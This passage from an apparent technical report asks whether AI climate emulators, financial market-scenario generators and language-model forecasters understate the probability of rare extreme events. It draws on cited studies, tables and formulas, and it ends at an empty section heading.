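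To estimate how often a heat wave occurs, an analyst lets the emulator run freely for thousands of simulated years and counts the heat waves. Errors in timing don't affect the count, though they would matter in a forecast. But the emulator has to generate the conditions that lead to a heat wave, and a small bias repeated at every step can shift its whole climate.

A slight error in an emulator's weather distribution can badly distort its estimates of how often rare events occur. Suppose the temperature of the hottest week of the year follows a normal distribution, and an emulator makes the mean too low by a tenth of a standard deviation and the standard deviation 5% too small. It then gives the 10-year heat wave a return period of about 14 years, an error that might pass unnoticed, but it gives the 2,000-year heat wave a return period of about 5,600 years.

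An emulator can still generate events absent from its training data, because an extreme heat wave develops through many short steps, each of which may be fairly ordinary. The data can contain all the steps without containing the whole sequence.

### A test with 92,000 unseen years

The long-simulation test described earlier needs a physical model that takes little computing power to run. *Solving the lack of data issue for machine learning for rare climate events* (Lancelin, Bouchet and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test using PlaSim, a coarse climate model that their group ran for about 100,000 simulated years in an unchanging climate. In *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather Extremes?*, Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues (2026) trained two emulators on 100 of those years, ran them for 92,000 simulated years, and compared the results with 92,000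 PlaSim years not used in training. A 2,000-year event should occur about 46 times in those PlaSim years, so the estimate of its frequency has a standard error of about 15%.

Both emulators stayed stable, had average biases of a few percent, and produced events well beyond the training data. The weather patterns behind their 100 most extreme heat events over France resembled PlaSim's. But the return periods could be wrong. One emulator, with an architecture like Pangu-Weather's, consistently understated extremes. Wikner and colleagues attribute this to spectral bias, a tendency to learn large-scale patterns better than fine detail.

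In *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems*, Zhou, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trace this bias to training on squared error, which shrinks predictions towards the average and favours large-scale features. Over a long run, fine detail and some local peaks gradually disappear. Generative emulators keep more detail because they draw one possible next state instead of averaging over all of them. Zhou and colleagues tested several on PlaSim and found low biases in the ten-year average climate, but such averages contain little information about 2,000-year events.

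Both emulators also made errors that varied with the season, which seem to have come from leaving out soil moisture. Wet soil cools the air through evaporation, while dry soil lets it heat up, so a dry spring can make a summer heat wave worse. PlaSim simulates the land, but the emulators had no variable for the water in it. *Beyond the Unseen* (Wikner, Arcomano and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to add one and measure whether the return periods improve, which would test this explanation.

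Other emulators also lose the land's memory of earlier weather. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, examined three versions of ACE2, none of which includes soil moisture. In summer, the correlation between land temperatures on different days fell below 0.1 within 8 days, compared with 11 or 12 days in the training data. The correlation between evaporation and rain two to four weeks earlier was about a fifth as strong as it should have been. NeuralGCM, which combines learned components with physical equations, also lacks soil moisture. Its link between evaporation and earlier rain was also too weak, but its summer temperatures seemed to persist as long as they should, so missing soil moisture may not fully explain ACE2's temperature errors.

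Wikner and colleagues then corrected the emulators' mean and standard deviation. If $m$ and $s$ are PlaSim's mean and standard deviation, and $\hat m$ and $\hat s$ are the emulator's, the usual form of this correction replaces each emulated value $x$ with

$$x' = m + \frac{s}{\hat s}\,(x - \hat m).$$

After this correction, the emulators were more accurate than extreme value fits. The correction shifts and stretches the distribution but leaves its shape parameter γ unchanged. Its success therefore suggests that much of the error was in the distribution's centre and width, and that the shape of the temperature tail was roughly right.

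An emulator may outperform an extreme value fit because it uses more of the data. A fit to 100 years at one location depends on a few extreme values, while the emulator is trained on every time step over the whole globe. But an emulator could outperform such a fit and still be inaccurate. Even the correction is uncertain if it relies on 100 yearly values, because the standard error of $s$ is then about 7%. For a normal distribution, an error of that size in either direction would change the estimated return period of a 2,000-year event to about 950 or 5,000 years.

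Without a correction, an emulator can give poor estimates of how often even fairly common events occur. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, ran an emulator 50,000 times from PlaSim's early-July conditions and counted week-long heat waves in France and the US Midwest about a month later. The emulator got both the average and the variability wrong, and its return periods were inaccurate even for events expected about once a decade. In France, its estimate matched PlaSim's at a return period of about 2,000 years, but only because the two curves happened to cross there, so it must have overstated the risk on one side of that point and understated it on the other. Each run lasted about five weeks, so these errors can develop without centuries of drift.

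The same paper fitted generalized Pareto distributions to samples of 400 PlaSim summers. The range of estimates included the correct return periods, but for 10,000-year events it was up to four times as wide as the range from a method that uses the emulator only to steer PlaSim towards rare events.

### Does ACE2 make extreme rainfall too mild?

Paciorek and Cooley's 10,560 years of ACE2 weather cannot be compared with a long reference record, because ACE2 was trained on the single record in ERA5. As Paciorek and Cooley included more emulated years, the wettest emulated day in most US grid cells became wetter than the wettest day in ERA5. ACE2 can therefore produce heavier rainfall than it was trained on, but this does not show that it produces such rainfall at the right rate.

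The shape of ACE2's rainfall tail is more worrying. Paciorek and Cooley estimated that the shape parameter, γ, is negative in 56% of grid cells in the contiguous United States, while earlier studies generally found positive values. A negative γ means that rainfall has a finite upper limit. If the real value is positive, a dam designer who relied on ACE2 could build a spillway that is far too small.

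One explanation is that ACE2's tail is too thin. ACE2 trains on squared error, which Paciorek and Cooley note is known to smooth weather across neighbouring grid cells. They also drove the whole run with only 22 years of sea surface temperatures, repeated 40 times, which may have limited the weather ACE2 could produce. ERA5 also tends to show less of the heaviest local rain than weather stations record, so ACE2 would have too thin a tail even if it reproduced ERA5 perfectly.

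The other explanation is that earlier studies, which had only short records, used thresholds that were too low and so overestimated γ. Paciorek and Cooley cite a 2020 study by Ben Alaya and colleagues that found a similar fall in γ at higher thresholds in 1,750 simulated years from a regional climate model. That model uses physical equations, so the fall is not unique to emulators. But a fall in γ does not imply that the true value is negative, and both explanations could be partly right.

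An analyst could start to separate them by comparing ACE2 and ERA5 on equal amounts of data. The analyst would split the ACE2 run into 127 pieces of 83 years, the length of the ERA5 record, then fit each piece and ERA5 using the low thresholds of earlier studies. If γ were clearly lower in the ACE2 pieces than in ERA5 across many grid cells, ACE2's tail would be too thin even at levels that can be checked against the record. If the values matched, low thresholds would more likely explain the disagreement with earlier studies, although ACE2 could still be wrong about rarer extremes.

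Researchers could test the far tail by fitting GPDs with high thresholds to a very long physical simulation and to an emulator trained on a short part of it. A negative γ only in the emulator would suggest that the emulator is at fault, while a negative γ in both would support the threshold explanation. The PlaSim simulation could be used, since Lancelin and colleagues' 2026 plan for it includes severe tropical rainfall. Researchers would need to compare ERA5 with rain gauges separately to assess its shortage of heavy rain.

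The choice of statistical method can also push the estimate too high, rather than too low. Paciorek and Cooley had 10,560 years of emulated data, so they could read the 1,000-year rainfall from it almost directly. GPD fits with high thresholds agreed with that value, but GEV fits to annual maxima, the most common method, gave levels that were much too high, especially in the wettest places. The largest storm in most years is an ordinary one, so these fits estimate the far tail mainly from ordinary storms. Using maxima over 5, 10 or 20 years removed the problem, but ERA5 contains only four complete 20-year blocks. An analyst who fitted a GEV to annual maxima from ACE2's output might get a plausible answer because the method's upward bias offset a tail that was too thin.

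### Emulators that generate samples

Bouabid and colleagues' 2025 emulator is a diffusion model that generates maps of monthly temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind for a given global average temperature, without stepping through time. Bouabid and colleagues tested it on the years 2080–2100 in an emissions scenario left out of training. Across regions and seasons, its extreme quantiles were mostly within 10% of those in the climate model it imitates. It modestly understated the most extreme humidity and wind, but in many regions it clearly overstated the most extreme rainfall.

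If a quantity is normally distributed with mean zero and an emulator makes every value 10% too small, the 1-in-1,000 value becomes about three times too rare and the 1-in-100,000 value about nine times. Most of the errors in the 2025 emulator's tail were also statistically significant. Monthly averages are an easy test because averaging brings extremes closer to the rest of the distribution.

In *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator of a global storm-resolving model*, Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026) describe HiRO-ACEv2, an emulator that works on much finer scales. A version of ACE2 simulates global weather on a 100 km grid, and a diffusion model then adds detail down to 3 km. Both were trained on nine years of output from X-SHiELD, a physical model detailed enough to simulate individual storms.

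Kwa and colleagues improved the tails by changing how the diffusion model trains and generates samples. Its training method came from image generation, where pixel values have narrow limits, but the heaviest rainfall can be far more than ten standard deviations above average. The earlier version was trained with too little noise of that size. Spreading the training more evenly over noise levels, up to very high ones, made the simulated extreme rainfall more accurate. This fits Hammani and Boyer's finding that with a longer noising process, the tail stays accurate further out.

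Kwa and colleagues improved their model's extreme wind and pressure by using separate networks for high and low noise. In the low-noise network, they cut the weight of rainfall errors to a fifth of what it had been, because those errors had dominated the training. They also trained on tropical regions eight times as heavily as on others, which improved the model's rain and wind in cyclones.

With these changes, the distributions of rain and wind closely matched X-SHiELD's up to the 99.9999th percentile in a year left out of training. At a single location, a one-in-a-million six-hourly value would occur about once every 700 years. But the comparison pools one year of values from about 48 million grid cells, so about 70,000 values lie above that percentile, and most of them could come from neighbouring cells in a few severe storms. The match is good evidence that the model can generate very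 intense weather, but it cannot show whether the model gets a 700-year storm right at any particular site.

The emulator's errors for tropical cyclones go in both directions. When the diffusion model added detail to X-SHiELD's own cyclones, it tended to underestimate peak winds above about 40 metres per second. But in a free ten-year run, the full system produced more cyclones with very high total wind energy than X-SHiELD did. An insurer could therefore underestimate the worst local damage and overestimate how often large, powerful storms occur.

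Legasa, Doury and colleagues (2026) found in *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* that diffusion models reproduced a regional model's general climate very well, but that their uncertainty ranges missed some extreme rainfall events.

### Matching a model or matching the climate

Most of these tests measure how well an emulator matches its parent, the model or dataset it learned from. But an emulator can also inherit its parent's errors. FGN and GenCast, for example, may have inherited ERA5's weak cyclone winds. Zhang separated inherited errors from new ones by comparing versions of ACE2 that had the same architecture but different parents. The physical model SHiELD has 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days over land as ERA5, depending on the temperature threshold. The version of ACE2 trained on SHiELD had a similar excess, while the version trained on ERA5 generally matched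 ERA5's count. An emulator that matched SHiELD more closely would therefore still overstate extreme heat.

For rainfall, the inherited error can go the other way. In *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026) built a daily version of the diffusion emulator. It passed the usual test by accurately reproducing the rainfall tail of its parent climate model. But that model produces too little heavy rain compared with ERA5, satellites and gauges, so the emulator also understated real rainfall.

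Matching the past climate is also not enough if the climate is changing. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026) describes a comparison in which atmospheric emulators trained on ERA5 gave mostly unreliable responses to uniformly warmer oceans. The PlaSim experiment avoided this problem by keeping the climate constant.

Bouabid and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the parent model's errors while preserving the response to warming. They trained an emulator on a coarse climate model's simulations of the past and future, then briefly on historical data from a better source. To test this, they used a high-resolution model as a stand-in for reality and gave the emulator only one simulation of that model's past. The emulator then closely matched the high-resolution model's rainfall tail for 2080–2100, when the simulated world was more than 3 °C warmer than in the historical period.

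When Bouabid and colleagues used ERA5 as the historical source, the emulator projected that rainfall events that occurred once every 50 years on average in the late nineteenth century would become about four times as frequent over land at 3 °C of warming. Its projections were often at the upper end of the range from conventional climate models, or above it. The conventional models may understate the increase, but the emulator occasionally generates implausibly large rainfall, and the researchers warn that it may overestimate how often records are broken.

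## Do generated market scenarios understate financial losses?

Some market generators produce too few large losses and others far too many. A single model's estimates can also change during training. In a test on stock returns from after the training period, most generators badly understated large losses, but so did plain resampling of past returns. Much of that error therefore came from the training data rather than the generators.

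### What banks and insurers need

A bank can run its trading positions through thousands of generated price paths and estimate VaR and ES from the resulting losses. An insurer can do the same with its investments, and both can use the paths in which markets crash as stress tests. In an early example, *Time Series Simulation by Conditional Generative Adversarial Net* (2019), a GAN estimated VaR and ES better than historical simulation, which calculates both directly from past returns. The paper also used the GAN to generate possible scenarios for CCAR, the US Federal Reserve's capital review of large banks.

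Regulators base capital requirements on losses far out in the tail. The Bank for International Settlements' market-risk standards use the daily ES at 97.5% mentioned earlier, as well as a one-year VaR at 99.9% for banks that model default risk themselves. Solvency II, the European Union's insurance law, requires insurers to hold enough capital to cover the one-year VaR at 99.5%, the loss they are expected to exceed in one year out of 200.

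Routine backtests check much less extreme losses. Under the market-risk standards, a trading desk's losses may exceed its 99% VaR on up to 12 days a year before the desk loses permission to use its own model, although a correct model would average 2.5 such days. A desk whose losses exceed its VaR three times as often as they should would still pass about 96% of the time.

### Agreement at 95%

Hounwanou and Gaba (2025), in *Deep Generative Models for Synthetic Financial Data*, trained a VAE and TimeGAN, a GAN designed for time series, on daily S&P 500 returns from January 2000 to June 2024. The table gives VaR and ES as daily losses.

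| Measure | Real returns | TimeGAN | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 1.27% | 1.30% | 1.19% |
| 95% VaR | 2.11% | 2.05% | 1.92% |
| 95% ES | 2.88% | 2.79% | 2.63% |

TimeGAN understated both measures by about 3% and the VAE by about 9%. The VAE's volatility was also 6% too low, so most of its understatement could come from returns that varied too little overall. Hounwanou and Gaba found that the VAE smoothed extreme movements. But ARIMA-GARCH, a conventional time-series model, also underestimated tail risk, and it matched the overall distribution less well than either generator.

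These figures may contain little information about the tails. Hounwanou and Gaba describe calculating VaR and ES from the volatility and the quantiles of a normal distribution. Under this method, two series with the same mean and volatility get the same VaR and ES even if only one of them contains crashes. The published numbers do not quite fit the method, though, because ES is about 1.37 times VaR for the real returns and both generators, while the normal formulas would give a ratio of about 1.25.

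Even an exact match at 95% would barely constrain the higher levels. The next table compares a normal distribution and a Student-t with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail. Both have the same 95% VaR as the real index.

| Distribution | 95% VaR | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | 99.9% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.11% | 2.98% | 3.00% | 3.96% |
| Student-t | 2.11% | 4.07% | 4.52% | 9.16% |

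If real returns followed the Student-t, a normal generator would match the 95% VaR exactly but understate the 97.5% ES by a third and the 99.9% VaR by more than half. Measuring more carefully at 99.9% would not help much, because of the roughly 6,200 trading days in the S&P 500 data, about 300 lie beyond the 95% VaR and only six beyond the 99.9% VaR.

### Training on VaR and ES

Most generators train on an overall measure of the difference between generated and real data. *Tail-GAN* (Cont, Cucuringu and colleagues, 2022) points out that typical values dominate such measures. Its generator trains instead on the VaR and ES of trading strategies that the user chooses, such as holding a fixed portfolio or buying after prices fall. Each strategy turns a price path into one number, its profit or loss, so the generator has to match a set of one-dimensional tails, which is much easier than matching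 the tail of the joint distribution of all prices.

This requires a score that is best, on average, when both VaR and ES are correct. No such score exists for ES alone, but there is a family of them for the pair. Let $x$ be the profit, with losses negative, and let $\alpha$ be the tail probability, such as 5%. If $v$ and $e$ are the proposed VaR and ES, also negative for losses, a simple member of the family is

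$$S(v,e,x) = H'(e)\left[e - v + \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(v-x,\,0)\right] - H(e),$$

where $H$ is any increasing, strictly convex function, such as the exponential. Lower scores are better. The expected score depends on $v$ only through

$$A(v) = v - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(v-X,\,0)\big].$$

$A$ is largest when $v$ is the true VaR, and its value there is the true ES. In the earlier trading book with worst losses of 10, 12, 15, 23 and 40 million dollars, $v = -10$ gives $A = -20$, while $v = -12$ gives $-20.4$. When $v$ is the true VaR, the derivative of the expected score with respect to $e$ is $H''(e)(e - \mathrm{ES})$, so the expected score is lowest when $e$ equals the true ES.

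Tail-GAN trains two networks with a different score from the same family. The discriminator learns to estimate VaR and ES from a set of profits and losses, and the generator learns to produce paths whose estimates match those from the real data. Cont and colleagues proved that a large enough generator can match VaR and ES as closely as desired if the data have a finite moment of some order above one. They did not prove that training will find such a generator. The result is compatible with the Lipschitz theorem, which restricts the tail only in the limit.

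The training score tests the generator only on the chosen strategies. If every strategy holds a single stock, the score doesn't penalize a generator for simulating independent crashes in stocks that really crash together. Strategies that hold several stocks reduce this problem, but a bank's next portfolio may depend on a combination that none of them covers.

The training also guards against understated losses only at the chosen confidence level. Suppose a strategy has a 95% VaR of 2 and an ES of 3, so losses beyond the VaR exceed it by 1 on average. If those excesses are uniform between 0 and 2, the 99.9% VaR is 3.96. If they are exponential, it is 5.91, and if they follow a GPD with $\gamma = 0.5$, it is 8.07. All three tails have the same VaR and ES at 95%, so the training does not favor the correct one.

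### Errors that change during training

Zhao and colleagues, who argued that training provides little reliable signal about the tail, compared Tail-GAN with other generators on 65 strategies. They used a simulated process with a known answer and real prices of four large US stocks and one index fund, sampled every nine seconds. Each path covered 15 minutes. They trained the market generators on data from November 2019 and tested them on data from the first week of December.

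Every method estimated VaR and ES from 1,000 paths. For the diffusion model, Zhao and colleagues drew the paths either from a single checkpoint or from 20 checkpoints saved during one training run, with 50 paths from each. They call the second approach Diachronic Sample Integration. The table gives average errors at the 95% level and the share of trials in which each method failed the Kupiec test on simulated data.

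| Method | Error, simulated data | Error, market data | Failed Kupiec test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 3.4% | 11.4% | 17% |
| Ordinary GAN | 17.3% | 29.9% | 70% |
| Tail-GAN | 5.1% | 12.1% | 34% |
| Diffusion, one checkpoint | 7.7% | 22.3% | 54% |
| Diffusion, 20 checkpoints | 3.7% | 10.6% | 20% |

Training on VaR and ES reduced the ordinary GAN's error by more than half, and pooling checkpoints did the same for the diffusion model. Errors were larger further out in the tail. At the 99% level on market data, they were 17.8% for Tail-GAN, 27.3% for the single diffusion checkpoint and 12.2% for the pooled checkpoints.

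But neither improved method clearly beat historical simulation, which needs no neural network. The pooled diffusion model did slightly better on market data and slightly worse on simulated data, but both differences are within the variation between runs. This test therefore gives a bank little reason to use a generator instead of its historical data for estimates at 95%.

The backtests are also hard to interpret. Estimates from the correct distribution failed the Kupiec test in 16% of trials, probably because 1,000 draws give a noisy VaR estimate. The pooled model's 20% failure rate is therefore close to the best possible. A joint test of VaR and ES rejected the single-checkpoint diffusion model only 0.06% of the time, although that model failed the Kupiec test in more than half the trials. Passing the joint test is therefore weak evidence that a model's tail is accurate.

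Pooling works only if the checkpoints make different mistakes. If $b$ is the error that all checkpoints share, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rest, and $K_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of effectively independent checkpoints, the squared error from training is proportional to

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K_{\text{eff}}}.$$

Pooling checkpoints reduces their random error but not the bias they share. For each strategy, about 59% of the diffusion model's checkpoints erred in the more common direction, close to the 50% expected by chance. Its errors were therefore mostly random, and a single checkpoint might overstate losses almost as easily as understate them. For the ordinary GAN the figure was 85%, and pooling barely reduced its error. Tail-GAN's checkpoints were so similar that 200 of them provided only about as much information as 30 independent ones.

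The advantage of training on VaR and ES may depend on the rest of the model's design. In *Risk Management with Feature-Enriched Generative Adversarial Networks (FE-GAN)* (2024), an ordinary GAN and Tail-GAN estimated the 95% VaR about equally well when both received an input sequence built from the data's mean and variance, and Tail-GAN was only slightly better at estimating ES.

All these market results come from 15-minute periods in two quiet months. Periods in the worst 5% occur several times a week, so the errors are a poor guide to how well the generators would simulate a crash.

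### Removing the Lipschitz restriction

Engel, Lee and Stillman (2026), in *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*, tried a generator whose output can jump. The method, SDOT, divides the space of random inputs into equally probable cells, one for each day in the training data, and maps each cell to that day's returns. A small change in the input can cross from a quiet day's cell to a crash's cell, so the map is not Lipschitz and does not have to stretch the noise to reach the crash. SDOT then creates new days by blending the returns of some neighbouring cells.

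Engel and colleagues at the simulation company Simudyne compared SDOT with five neural generators and with resampling, which draws past days at random. They first used simulated returns with rare jumps for 100 stocks, at four levels of severity. They then trained the methods on real S&P 500 stock returns from 1962 to 2004 and tested them on returns from 2005 to 2026. The table shows the ratio of extreme returns, those more than four standard deviations from zero, in each method's output to those in the test data. A ratio below one means the method generated too few extremes.

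| Method | Simulated, mildest jumps | Simulated, most severe jumps | Real stocks, 2005–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| SDOT | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Flow matching | 1.08 | 2.76 | 0.22 |
| OT-Flow | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Continuous normalizing flow | 0.70 | 201 | 11.6 |
| Diffusion model | 1.04 | 35 | 1.42 |
| GAN | 0.44 | 6.80 | 0.60 |

The overstatement is clearest in the simulated results. With the most severe jumps, the diffusion model generated 35 times the correct number of extremes and the continuous flow about 200 times, while OT-Flow, another kind of flow, generated only a tenth. Engel and colleagues attribute both errors to the Lipschitz restriction. A generator that stretches the noise too little never reaches the jumps, while one that stretches it enough to reach them also puts too many values in between. The excess of extremes is consistent with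 the Lipschitz theorem, because a tail can be far too thick at four standard deviations and still be too thin in the limit.

But these simulations exaggerate the problem. To match how often real stocks have extreme days, Engel and colleagues made the simulated stocks almost motionless between jumps. A typical move on a day without a jump is about 0.006%, compared with more than 1% for the actual index. Real returns have no such gap between quiet days and crashes, so they should be easier for generators to learn. With the mildest jumps, flow matching and the diffusion model were closer to the correct number than SDOT.

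On real stocks, the continuous flow's average of 11.6 is almost meaningless because its standard deviation across five runs was 12.7. The diffusion model's 1.42 is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.83. All the other methods produced too few extremes, including resampling, which copies the training data exactly. Engel and colleagues conclude that markets after 2004 differed from those before. They set a stock's returns to zero for years when it was not in the index, which may have made the training data look calmer than the market was.

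Whichever explanation is right, a generator that perfectly matched the tail of the 1962–2004 data would still have badly understated the losses that followed. For random portfolios, the error in the 99% expected shortfall was 51% for both SDOT and resampling. The diffusion model had the smallest error, 38%, perhaps because it generated too many extremes, which partly made up for the shortage of extremes in the training period.

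SDOT also cannot generate a larger loss on a stock than the largest in its training data, because it blends past days, and a blend of two days is never worse for a stock than the worse of the two. Removing the Lipschitz restriction lets SDOT reproduce the crashes in the training data, but an insurer who needs to estimate a 1-in-200-year loss would still have to extrapolate.

Data cleaning can change the tail before training. Engel and colleagues removed daily moves larger than 95%, which they attribute to faulty records of delisted stocks. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which rises as extreme values account for more of the variance. Kurtosis was 34 with a cut-off of 50%, 88 with their cut-off of 95%, and 263 with a cut-off of 100%. When they instead reduced the most extreme values to the 99.9th percentile, it fell to 11. Data cleaned that way would have far too thin a tail, and no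 generator trained on it could restore the missing extremes.

### Stress scenarios rarer than the training data

A stress test asks what happens when several firms or portfolios suffer large losses at once. Gupta and Deo worked out what a generator must preserve for its answers to remain valid at levels beyond its training data. Let $\xi$ be the vector of market shocks, and suppose it has a power-law tail with index $s$, which is $1/\gamma$. For a set $A$ of severe outcomes, such as every bank losing more than one unit, the probability of the same pattern at $u$ times the size satisfies

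$$u^{s}\,P(\xi/u \in A) \to \nu(A) \quad \text{as } u \to \infty.$$

The limit $\nu$, called the tail measure, describes which shocks become large together and in what proportions. Gupta and Deo proved that a generator gets the probabilities of all such joint stresses right in the limit if and only if its tail measure is correct. The result covers losses that grow in proportion to the shocks once the shocks are large, as they do in some models of fire sales and of defaults that spread from firm to firm.

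A regulator could underestimate the risk of three firms failing together even after checks on every firm and every pair of firms have succeeded. Gupta and Deo constructed two systems of three reinsurers that match in every firm's tail and every pair's tail dependence. When the total loss is extreme, the chance that all three firms each bear more than a quarter of it is 5.3% in one system and 7.2% in the other.

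The SSGEN generator learns the proportions of a joint stress from moderately extreme cases, such as the largest 10%, and draws its overall size from a power law with tail exponent $s$. It can therefore simulate stresses larger than any in the data, but their probability depends on $s$. If the true value is 2.5, a stress four times as large is 32 times rarer. An estimate of 3 would make it 64 times rarer, understating its probability by half.

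It also assumes that the proportions stay the same as the shocks grow, which can lead a generator to overstate joint crashes. For example, when one of the earlier wind and flood losses, with normal dependence and a correlation of 0.5, passes its 1-in-100 level, the other does so about 13% of the time. A generator that kept this share constant would have both losses pass their 1-in-10,000 levels once in 77,000 years, but the correct figure is once in 430,000 years. Data from moderate crashes may not show whether the share also falls in markets as shocks grow.

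A reverse stress test starts from a given loss and looks for the most likely scenario that would cause it. The answer depends on the probability density at individual points, so correct probabilities for broad classes of outcomes are not enough. In simulations with five firms and a joint stress of 2% probability, the scenario SSGEN found was on average 88% as likely as the true answer, compared with 71% for a fitted Student-t model. At 1% probability, the figures were 84% and 79%. However, with 1,000 observations, the training data would contain 10 to 20 examples of these stresses on average, so the experiment does not test stresses missing from the record.

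## Do language models understate unlikely events when asked for probabilities?

Whether language models understate unlikely events depends on how the analyst asks. When models give a range for a quantity, the true value falls outside it far more often than the stated confidence level implies, so they understate the chance of surprising values. When they give a probability for a single event, hedging can make them overstate the chance of the rarest events, but in one test unlikely events happened more often than forecast. Benchmarks contain too few events with probabilities below 1% to show which error is more common there. When models write scenarios or imitate groups of people, limited evidence suggests their output varies too little.

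An analyst worried about a bank run could ask a language model for the probability that the bank loses a fifth of its deposits next quarter, ask for a range that should contain the loss 99% of the time, or have the model play 10,000 depositors and then count how many withdraw. The model produces each answer separately, so they need not agree. It could put the probability at 3%, give a range whose upper end is well below a fifth, and simulate a crowd in which almost nobody withdraws.

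### How hedging overstates rare events

A model hedges when it moves its answers toward 50%. If it gives 3% for an event that happens 0.3% of the time, it overstates the risk tenfold, and an insurer that priced a policy on that answer would charge about ten times too much. A shift of the same size from 40% to 42.7% would overstate the risk by only about 7%.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that searches the news and combines ten forecasts from a language model. They report that models often give about 60% to events that deserve 85%, and 95% to outcomes that are already certain. To undo this, they multiply the log-odds of each forecast $p$ by a fixed factor:

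$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \sqrt{3}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Model's forecast | Corrected forecast | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 1.2-fold |
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.6-fold |
| 3% | 0.24% | 12-fold |
| 1% | 0.035% | 29-fold |

The correction improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). But the largest gains came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, so the improvement is weak evidence that the correction is right at 1%. If the model's original 1% forecast was accurate, the correction makes the event look 29 times rarer than it is.

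The Brier score cannot show whether language models understate unlikely events, because forecasting 3% for an event with a 0.3% chance adds only 0.0007 to the score on average, less than 1% of the system's total.

Averaging several forecasts can also raise small probabilities. If nine runs of a model give 0.3% and the tenth gives 30%, the mean is 3.3% but the median is 0.3%. Alur and colleagues found almost identical Brier scores for means and medians, so an analyst can't use the score to choose between them, even when the mean and median differ tenfold.

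Instructions may add to the hedging. *AlphaBet* (2026) instructs a forecasting agent never to give a probability of 0 or 1 unless an outcome is truly impossible or certain, because a confident error is the worst mistake. This is sensible advice, but a model that follows it and answers in whole percentages cannot go below 1%, which is a hundred times too high for a 1-in-10,000 event.

Not every forecaster hedges. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of correction to GPT-5.1's forecasts, and the Brier score got 1.7% worse. The direction of the error can also depend on the subject. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. A correction fitted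 to one set of questions could therefore worsen forecasts on another.

People make similar errors. Alur and colleagues found that forecasts from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, also improved when pushed away from 50%. The best factor was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the language model system.

People also overestimate memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides, according to research described in *CogBias* (2026). Hedging, by contrast, raises every small probability, whether or not the event is memorable. A language model might make both errors, since its training text presumably covers plane crashes much more than common causes of death.

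### How often do the unlikely events happen?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tests language models' calibration with KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The models saw only each question and the rules for resolving it.

Claude Opus 4.5 gave probabilities below 10% to 36 events. Its forecasts for them averaged 5.4%, but seven (19.4%) happened, almost four times the forecast rate. If the forecasts had been right and the events independent, the chance of seven or more happening would have been about 0.3%. The model was also overconfident about events it considered likely. It gave 20 events an average probability of 94.6%, but only 14 (70%) happened.

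The results for the other four models are hard to interpret. Nel asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave only one probability below 50%. It seems to have often given its confidence in its own answer instead.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, had more favourable results. It tested 23 models on 72,136 yes-or-no questions about 1,367 events. OpenAI's o3 had the best calibration, and its forecasts below 10% or above 90% almost always pointed to the right outcome. But the models saw current market prices, which may account for much of their accuracy. The questions are also far from independent, since there are about 53 per event. Three-quarters of the events are in sports, where asking whether each team in a 30-team league will win the title produces 29 questions whose answer is no. And if outcomes that a model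 puts at 5% almost never happen, the model is overstating their probability.

Li, Li and Cong (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, 2026) gave models 3,000 Polymarket questions without any news or prices. On questions resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, slightly better than the score of roughly 0.216 from always forecasting the overall share of events that happened. Li and colleagues describe the models as converging on the same hedged predictions. The models' errors on individual questions were also correlated, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a small probability is right.

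These results contain little information about probabilities below 1%, because Nel groups all forecasts from 0 to 10% together, as do Yang and colleagues. The 36 forecasts in Nel's lowest group average 5.4%, so at most 18 of them can have been below 1%.

Such a wide group can hide large errors. Suppose a model gives 500 events a 0.1% chance when the correct figure is 1%, and correctly gives another 500 events 5%. Its average forecast is 2.55%, and 3% of the events happen on average, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated despite a tenfold error in half its forecasts. An analyst would need about 3,000 events given 0.1% to resolve, with none happening, to show with 95% confidence that such events are that rare.

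An analyst can find some errors in a model's probabilities without waiting for outcomes. The chance of losing more than 20% of deposits cannot exceed the chance of losing more than 10%, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. If 20 outsiders in an election each have a 0.3% chance of winning, their chances should total 6%, but a model that gives each one 3% gives them 60% in total.

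Yuan and colleagues found that a model's forecasts are often inconsistent with one another when it answers each question separately. They trained a smaller model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together. This reduced the inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. However, consistent forecasts can still understate the probability of every disaster.

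### Ranges that are too narrow

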